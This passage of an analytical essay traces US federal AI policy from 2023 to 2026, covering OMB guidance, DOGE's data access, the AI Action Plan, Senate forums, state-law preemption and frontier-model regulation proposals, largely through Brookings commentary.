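The introduction to Brookings' anniversary roundtable had said that the order's tenets might outlive its repeal. OMB's new guidance on AI use allows a test of that forecast. On 3 April 2025, ten days after Trump's deadline, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) replaced Young's guidance of March 2024. OMB issued a companion memo on buying AI at the same time. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, said in the White House (2025) announcement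 that "unnecessary bureaucracy" and outdated purchasing had held agencies back.

Much of Biden's administrative structure remained. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* pointed out that agencies still needed chief AI officers, governance boards and published lists of their AI uses. At least 57 agencies had appointed chief AI officers by July 2024, and Vought gave any agency without one 60 days to appoint one.

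Vought merged Young's two categories, "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI, into "high-impact" AI. The definition quoted in Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* is much the same as before. For such uses, according to Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025), agencies must:

- test the system before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks
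- assess its impact before deployment
- monitor it afterwards
- train and oversee the people who use it
- offer timely human review and a chance to appeal
- collect feedback from users and the public, and act on it.

Agencies must still stop high-impact uses that do not comply. This is more than one would expect from the White House's language about bureaucracy. Several items on the list resemble principles in the 2022 Blueprint.

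The largest losses were in civil rights protections. Covington found that the new rules dropped the additional duties for rights-impacting AI. Young's rules had required agencies to check for unequal performance across demographic groups and consult the communities affected. The new impact assessments must consider privacy and civil rights, according to Ropes & Gray's *White House Issues Guidance on Use and Procurement of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), but an agency can discuss civil rights without measuring whether its software makes more mistakes about one group than another.

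Agencies also gained more discretion. Ropes & Gray noted that they were no longer generally required to follow NIST's AI standards and risk framework, though some of the framework's ideas survive in the required practices. The Federation of American Scientists found the new guidance similar to the old in many respects, but more flexible and agency-driven, with a risk of uneven protection. Tech Policy Press' *Accelerating AI in the US Government* was more critical. Biden's rules had required agencies to make sure vendors tested and evaluated rights-impacting systems, whereas in Tech Policy Press' account the new policy did little more than mention civil rights compliance and preserve agencies' access for evaluations.

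The forecast was right about the officers, boards and inventories, and about many of the safeguards, but wrong about the protection against discrimination that Turner Lee had praised in 2023. Existing law already required some of the surviving work, such as the inventories, so not all of it is evidence that the order had become embedded in the agencies.

Turner Lee had warned in November that rules also need people to apply them. In the July roundtable, Stephanie Pell doubted that agencies could carry out the new administration's AI security plans after it had purged federal workers on a large scale. Aaron Klein and Jude Poirier wrote there that the administration had dismantled the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Engler had praised the bureau's guidance to lenders on AI in 2022.

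The January orders did not mention the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept it at NIST. The center could still make voluntary testing agreements with companies and evaluate models for national security risks, but the department now presented it as a service to industry. As with the OMB guidance, the administration kept something it found useful but changed its priorities.

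### DOGE and the government's data

West had correctly predicted that agencies would use more AI, but by April 2025 he was worried about how the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), led by Musk, was using it. DOGE was reportedly using AI to analyze agencies' operations, monitor communications and find spending to cut. West and Stanger (2025) discussed the risks on TechTank on 21 April, in *How DOGE is using AI in government*. Allison Stanger, a professor at Middlebury College, had written about the value of government data to an AI company.

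Stanger explained that read-only access to a database is enough to copy it. Federal records show what people actually earned and spent, often in real time, and can cover decades of a person's life. Musk had said that AI developers had exhausted the public training data. A company with government records would have data that no competitor could get, and Musk owned an AI company, xAI. Stanger also feared that officials could use combined records to target political enemies.

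West asked whether centralizing data might be a good idea, since DOGE staff had complained on Fox News that each agency kept its records separately. Stanger conceded that poor information sharing had contributed to the failure to prevent the 11 September 2001 attacks. But she compared keeping records separate to the separation of powers, as an inefficiency that prevents anyone from controlling everything. She thought a government with all its data in one place would resemble China's.

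Her evidence about DOGE's competence was fairly concrete. Some of its reported discoveries came from a public spending database that is updated continuously, so a contract may show money committed before the receipts arrive, and someone who doesn't know this could mistake an ordinary contract for fraud. Her evidence about motives was weaker. She relied on media reports about DOGE's access and acknowledged that "we don't know exactly why they want all this access to data". The episode established a serious conflict of interest, but it did not establish that xAI had trained a model on federal records.

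OMB's new safeguards would do little about this risk. They apply when a system's output influences an important decision, whereas Stanger worried about the copying and combining of the data itself.

### The AI Action Plan

The administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, after receiving more than 10,000 public comments. The 28-page plan covered innovation, infrastructure and American influence abroad. In it, the administration proposed to remove regulations, build data centers, expand AI in government and promote exports of American AI. It also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. Trump signed orders alongside the plan, including one called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government".

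Scholars responded the following week in Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration’s AI Action Plan* (2025), a roundtable rather than a TechTank post. Turner Lee argued that making AI free of ideological bias would be "virtually impossible" because models learn from online text that reflects historical prejudice, and developers build their own values into them. Systems for lending, hiring or health care also depend on distinguishing between people. She wanted the government to fund more representative datasets and research on detecting bias, rather than "sanitized" training data.

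Her argument also implies that no amount of testing under the Biden administration would have produced a system without any bias. But agencies can measure and reduce differences in error rates between groups, while it is much harder to tell when a chatbot is ideologically neutral. She overstated the change when she wrote that NIST's work on reducing these risks would be eliminated, since the plan called for NIST to revise its framework.

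Friedler objected to the same part of the plan on grounds of free speech. Every AI company decides what its systems may produce, and she wrote that such decisions "are not for the government to make", even though some of them are poor. She and her collaborators had found, for example, that OpenAI's content filter was likely to block television violence, even from a PG-rated superhero cartoon.

One defence of the plan is that it concerned AI the government buys, and a customer may specify what it wants. A Brookings commentary of 31 July, *Trump’s executive orders politicize AI* (2025), argued that the standards were so vague that developers would have to guess what the president considered "woke". Large companies could absorb that risk more easily than start-ups. The rules would affect speech far beyond the government's own offices only if a company had to change the product it sells to everyone,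 rather than make a separate version for federal customers.

West called the plan's main aims "noble objectives" but thought the administration was undermining them by withdrawing federal grants from universities, creating new obstacles for foreign students, and punishing academics for their political views. He asked the president to reconcile what his "right and left hands are doing". Raj Korpan pointed out that the plan relied on the National Science Foundation to lead new AI research, yet the administration had canceled more than 1,600 of the foundation's active grants. This was the most damaging criticism in the roundtable because it applied even for readers who shared the plan's goals and had no sympathy for regulation.

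Wheeler also started from the plan's premise that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. He thought the plan could not produce such an ecosystem because it had no domestic competition policy. Without oversight, the dominant companies would be free to hold back rivals and slow the development of new applications. Turner Lee and Judy Wang thought the plan's silence on copyright also favored large companies. Trump had said in his speech that paying for everything used in training was "not doable", and they expected small creators to suffer most.

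Niam Yaraghi was much more favorable, calling the plan "forward-looking" and saying it "gets many things right". He liked its support for open-source models, secure access to government data, and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try products under supervision with some rules relaxed. These measures could help smaller developers as well as large ones, which partly answers Wheeler, although none of them would stop a dominant company from abusing its position. In health care, Yaraghi expected faster drug discovery and better diagnosis, and he approved of using AI to assist workers rather than replace them. He still wanted stronger privacy protection for patients and a commitment to keep clinicians involved in decisions.

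Ivan Lopez, also writing about health care, feared that the plan's "try-first" culture would put AI into clinics before anyone had tested it properly. He cited a review that found only 5% of language model studies had used data from real patient care. But he welcomed the plan's proposals for better evaluation, provided that hospitals acted on the results and poorer health systems got help to test AI on their own patients.

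## Congress, from the Senate forums to the dispute over state AI laws, 2023 to 2026

The Senate had begun its own study of AI before Biden signed his order. In June 2023, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer said that traditional committee hearings were not enough for AI and promised a series of "Insight Forums" with outside experts. He ran them with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The four called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group.

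### Nine meetings behind closed doors

The group held nine forums with more than 150 experts between 13 September and 6 December 2023. Each had a theme, such as the workforce, elections, privacy or national security. The senators later wrote that the forums were meant to "complement" hearings, which committees continued to hold.

The organizers kept the press out of the Senate forums, and the hosts moderated a discussion among the guests instead of questioning witnesses in turn. According to Miller's *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (2023), more than 65 senators came to the first forum but could not ask questions. Many participants published written statements, but there was no public record of how they answered each other.

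Critics complained that technology companies dominated the forums. That was true of the first and most visible one, where about 60% of the guests were well-known industry figures, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman. Later sessions were more mixed. Of the 108 people who attended the first six, Miller counted 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. The balance shifted back toward industry at the last forum, on national security, where the 21 participants included two civil liberties groups and one union.

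The fourth forum was also short, with two hours for 16 people to cover hiring, housing, finance, health care and facial recognition. Several people in the room said the head of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, got a notable share of that time. Dominique Harrison, who was about to become co-chair of Brookings' AI Equity Lab, wanted to say more about discrimination in bank lending but did not get another turn to speak.

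Two Brookings scholars took part under the institution's name. Jessica Brandt spoke at the elections forum on 8 November. In her statement, published by Brookings as *Propaganda, foreign interference, and generative AI* (2023), she expected generative AI to worsen existing threats more than create new ones, a more careful forecast than West's "tsunami". She doubted that a propagandist would bother with a deepfake when a real clip taken out of context might work just as well. Her newer worries were robocalls that could converse with voters, and large numbers of distinct, machine-written letters that would mislead members of Congress about what their constituents wanted.

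Turner Lee attended the seventh forum, on transparency and copyright, on 29 November. Her statement, Brookings' *Making AI more explainable to protect the public*, made three requests of Congress:

- a universal standard for telling consumers when a high-risk system is making decisions about them
- a formal commission to propose both voluntary guidance and binding rules
- a private right of action, which would let people harmed by AI sue for themselves.

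The third request depends on the first, because a rejected borrower cannot sue over a biased model without knowing that a model was involved. Turner Lee pointed out that people have no practical way to find out whether AI treated them differently from others in the same position. She also suggested a public rating for AI systems, modeled on the Energy Star labels on household appliances, and warned that watermarks alone would fail because researchers had already removed and forged them.

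### The Senate roadmap

The working group published its 31-page roadmap on 15 May 2024. In it, the senators listed areas where they saw some agreement and left the drafting of bills to committees.

They were most definite about funding, and wanted the federal government to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defense "as soon as possible". They took that figure from the National Security Commission on AI and proposed emergency appropriations to help reach it. The money would support research across the science agencies, work on advanced chips, testing at NIST, and a national resource to give academic researchers computing power and data.

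The group supported a comprehensive federal privacy law and wanted regulators to have access to the information they need to enforce existing laws against opaque systems. But it only asked committees to "consider" a ban on social scoring and to work out when mandatory testing before a model's release would be justified. On discrimination, the senators acknowledged that "some have concerns about the potential for disparate impact" and encouraged committees to explore the subject.

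West and Turner Lee discussed the roadmap on TechTank on 28 May. The episode summary, Brookings' *What to make of the new AI Roadmap* (2024), describes the $32 billion as a target for 2026. That year comes from the commission's 2021 report rather than the senators' recommendation. The summary also notes the main criticism, that the plan favored industry and offered too little protection against harm.

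*US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected responses from the critics, many of whom had worked on the subject for years. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, called the forums "a stalling tactic". Spencer Overton, a law professor, found the word "bias" only three times in the roadmap, two of them in the appendix. Venkatasubramanian, who had attended the second forum, thought it telling that the groups celebrating the roadmap were those most opposed to any governance of AI.

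Defenders of the Senate roadmap answered that the senators had struck a balance. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, made this argument in *BPC Applauds the Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Policy in the U.S. Senate*, and IBM's chief executive promised to help carry out the plan. Some critics also found things to like, including Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who credited the senators with understanding that privacy and safety can be forms of innovation.

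The roadmap's text mostly supports the critics. The senators named a dollar figure for research and endorsed particular bills to fund it, but they proposed most of the protections without a draft or a date. Frazier (2024), in *The Road to Regulating AI*, also noted complaints about the lack of detail. The best argument for the roadmap is that two Republicans had signed it, since any law would need votes from both parties.

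One of the group's suggestions, legislation on intimate images shared without consent, became law in May 2025, when Trump signed the Take It Down Act. The act made it a crime to publish such images, including AI-generated ones. The research money fared worse, because the administration was canceling National Science Foundation grants that spring.

### The Lieu and Clarke bills

While the forums were under way, Turner Lee interviewed two House Democrats who had AI bills of their own.

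In June 2023, Representative Ted Lieu of California introduced a bill, with Republican support, to create a national commission on AI. In the 25 September episode, *California Congressman Ted Lieu talks about the state of AI governance*, Turner Lee and Lieu (2023) discussed how experts in technology and civil rights could guide Congress toward suitable rules. The commission would have made proposals, leaving Congress to act on them. Turner Lee adopted the basic idea as the second request in her forum statement, but she gave the commission more power, describing it as "responsible for regulating AI".

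Representative Yvette Clarke of New York discussed her past and current AI bills that autumn in Brookings' *A conversation with Congresswoman Yvette Clarke (D-NY) on AI accountability*. The most ambitious was the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which she sponsored with Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker. It would have made companies assess the effects of algorithms they used for important decisions, such as who gets a job or a home, and report to the Federal Trade Commission.

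Turner Lee thought both bills "prudent and necessary" but also wanted a private right of action. Clarke's bill relied on public officials to enforce it, whereas a private right of action would let victims sue even if those officials did nothing. Businesses commonly object that such a right invites weak lawsuits brought to win a settlement. Turner Lee acknowledged that the details needed work and suggested that the commission could resolve them.

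Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. By then, House leaders had set up a task force of House members, co-chaired by Lieu, that did some of the work he had wanted outside experts to do. Clarke and Wyden reintroduced their bill in 2025.

### New powers or a new agency?

Lieu's commission would have postponed a question on which Brookings scholars already disagreed, namely who should do the regulating.

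In August 2023 Engler proposed that Congress strengthen existing agencies by letting them demand data and documents about algorithms in their fields and write binding rules for algorithms that make especially important decisions. The power to demand information would close the gap he had found at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. MacCarthy, who also preferred specialized agencies, supported the proposal.

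In a June 2023 Brookings commentary, *The three challenges of AI regulation*, Wheeler argued that AI moves too fast for regulators whose laws and procedures date from the industrial era. He had for some years advocated a new specialist agency that would oversee standards of behavior for digital companies and revise them as the technology changed. Chris Lewis, the head of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, made a similar case at the sixth forum, though he thought copyright and civil rights law could already handle some AI disputes.

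Which regulator is suitable depends largely on the source of the danger. A housing regulator has the relevant experience to deal with a landlord's screening software that wrongly rejects tenants, but no single existing agency is responsible for a general-purpose model that can help with cyberattacks as well as homework. Congress could therefore adopt both proposals, with a new body overseeing the most powerful models and existing agencies overseeing their uses.

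The senators' roadmap was closer to Engler's approach, since it asked committees to look for gaps in existing law and fill them. But that approach still depended on agencies being willing to act. New powers would not have protected the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from an administration determined to dismantle it, and a digital agency might have been just as vulnerable.

### From a moratorium to an executive order

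States passed their own laws while Congress debated. In the December 2024 TechTank episode *New developments in state technology policy*, West and Babwah Brennen (2024) said that states were increasingly shaping policy on AI, privacy and social media, with effects on companies well beyond their borders.

In May 2025 House Republicans tried to stop this by adding to a budget bill a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws that regulated AI. This was preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, but with almost no federal rules to take the place of the state ones. The Senate version tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Opposition to preemption was weaker than the margin suggests, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, voted for removal once it was clear that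 the moratorium would fail.

Trump then acted alone. On 11 December 2025 he signed an order meant to limit state regulation, telling reporters that AI companies needed a central source of approval, as Hendrix (2025), in *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order*, recounted. The order worked through several agencies:

- The Justice Department was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to list "onerous" state laws. The law firm Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* expected Colorado and California to be the main targets.
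- Agencies were to consider withholding discretionary grants from states with such laws, unless the states agreed not to enforce them while they received the money.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when a state law forces an AI company to deceive consumers, and so conflicts with the federal ban on deception.

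Sehgal (2026), in *AI Executive Order Presentation*, set out the last three for Vermont's legislature, which had to decide how seriously to take them.

The order did not cancel any state law. IA Magazine's *Trump Takes Aim at State Regulation of AI*, written for insurance agents, explained that only a statute could have done that. It added that the order gave the Justice Department no new powers and was unlikely to change the result of any lawsuit. Olivier Sylvain, a law professor at Fordham, predicted that the order would fail in court. The grant condition may matter more than the lawsuits, since a state could stop enforcing a valid law to keep its broadband money.

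The case for a single national standard doesn't depend on whether Trump chose a lawful way to get one. A developer that sells throughout the country may face dozens of laws with different definitions, audits and disclosures. A large company can pay lawyers to work through them, but a start-up may not be able to. Alternatively, every developer follows the rules of the strictest large state, and California legislators make rules for Texans, who cannot vote them out.

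### The February 2026 episode

West and Turner Lee took up the order in their annual forecast, Brookings' *Tech outlooks for 2026* (2026), published on 3 February.

Turner Lee agreed with the administration that American leadership in AI was important, but she objected that the White House wanted to displace the states while doing nothing itself to protect consumers. She called states "the protector of your grandmother's internet", because state attorneys general pursue fraud and scams. She also singled out the threat to broadband funding, which relates to her research on people without good internet access. Her argument would have much less force against a federal law that protected consumers at least as well as the states do.

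West feared that Trump was trying to "repeal federalism", and cited the use of the National Guard in cities and the withdrawal of grants from states that had not supported Trump. But he found this order "fairly narrowly crafted". He said it made exceptions for local rules on data centers and land use, and for the social media laws that several conservative states had passed. He thought Trump had included these exceptions to avoid legal challenges.

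That reading is too generous. The order's exceptions for child safety, data center infrastructure and states' own use of AI apply to the legislation that White House officials were to draft for Congress, and do not limit which laws the Justice Department may challenge. They are better evidence of what the administration thought Congress might accept than of restraint in the order itself.

West was more worried about time. He said that if the federal government held the states back for three or five years, "it's gonna be too late", because AI would by then be part of everything people do online and almost impossible to regulate. He suspected that many technology companies would like that. The order set no such period, though senators had discussed a five-year version of the moratorium the previous summer. West's warning is plausible for products that people come to depend on, but he goes too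 far in calling regulation almost impossible by then. Governments have regulated established industries such as cars and banking, though usually with more difficulty than if they had started earlier.

Later in the episode, West observed that California's privacy and AI laws become a de facto national standard because companies do not want to build a separate product for one state. Supporters of preemption make the same observation and consider it the problem, but West saw it as a way to get protections that Congress would not provide. For that reason he suggested watching New York City, where the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, was taking advice from Lina Khan, the former chair of the Federal Trade Commission. Turner Lee expected Mamdani to start with tenant-screening software, since he had campaigned on housing.

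The hosts also discussed Grok, the chatbot from Musk's xAI, which people were using to undress women in photographs. Turner Lee thought the outrage would push Congress to act. West said no national law prohibited the practice, but he overlooked the Take It Down Act. He was right that companies gain little credit by promising to obey the law where it requires little of them. Both wanted a federal privacy law, as they had for years.

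### Existential risk and the frontier companies

By spring 2026 the argument over preemption was moving back to Congress. WLF's *From Executive Orders to Legislation* (2026), the announcement of a legal panel held on 13 May, described momentum as shifting from Trump's order to proposals such as a National AI Legislative Framework. Two of the panelists, Chilson and Huddleston, had testified against Biden's order in 2024.

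The subject of catastrophic risk from AI also returned. At the eighth Insight Forum, in December 2023, Schumer had asked each of the 17 guests for their "p(doom)", the probability that advanced AI would end in catastrophe. Some found it surreal to hear the term in the Senate. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. Others thought discrimination and disinformation deserved attention first, partly because they might grow into larger dangers.

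In late 2026 West devoted an episode of Brookings' *TechTank* to existential risk, with Wheeler and William Galston, a Brookings scholar of politics and governance. According to the episode notes, policymakers were now taking the subject more seriously. The three discussed what government and business could do and how each option would affect safety and competition. Competition had been Wheeler's main concern about the AI Action Plan.

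By November 2026, some of the most detailed demands for regulation were coming from an AI company, Anthropic. That month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law for the leading AI developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Biden's order had only required companies to report on their training and tests.

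David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*. The guests at the eighth forum had quickly rejected the same accusation. The accusation still deserves an answer, because Anthropic can pay for evaluators and absorb delays more easily than a smaller rival can. One answer is to apply the rules only to the few companies training the most powerful models, as Amodei proposed. Such a law would not help a tenant turned away by faulty screening software, who would have to rely on older civil rights laws and whatever state laws were still in force.
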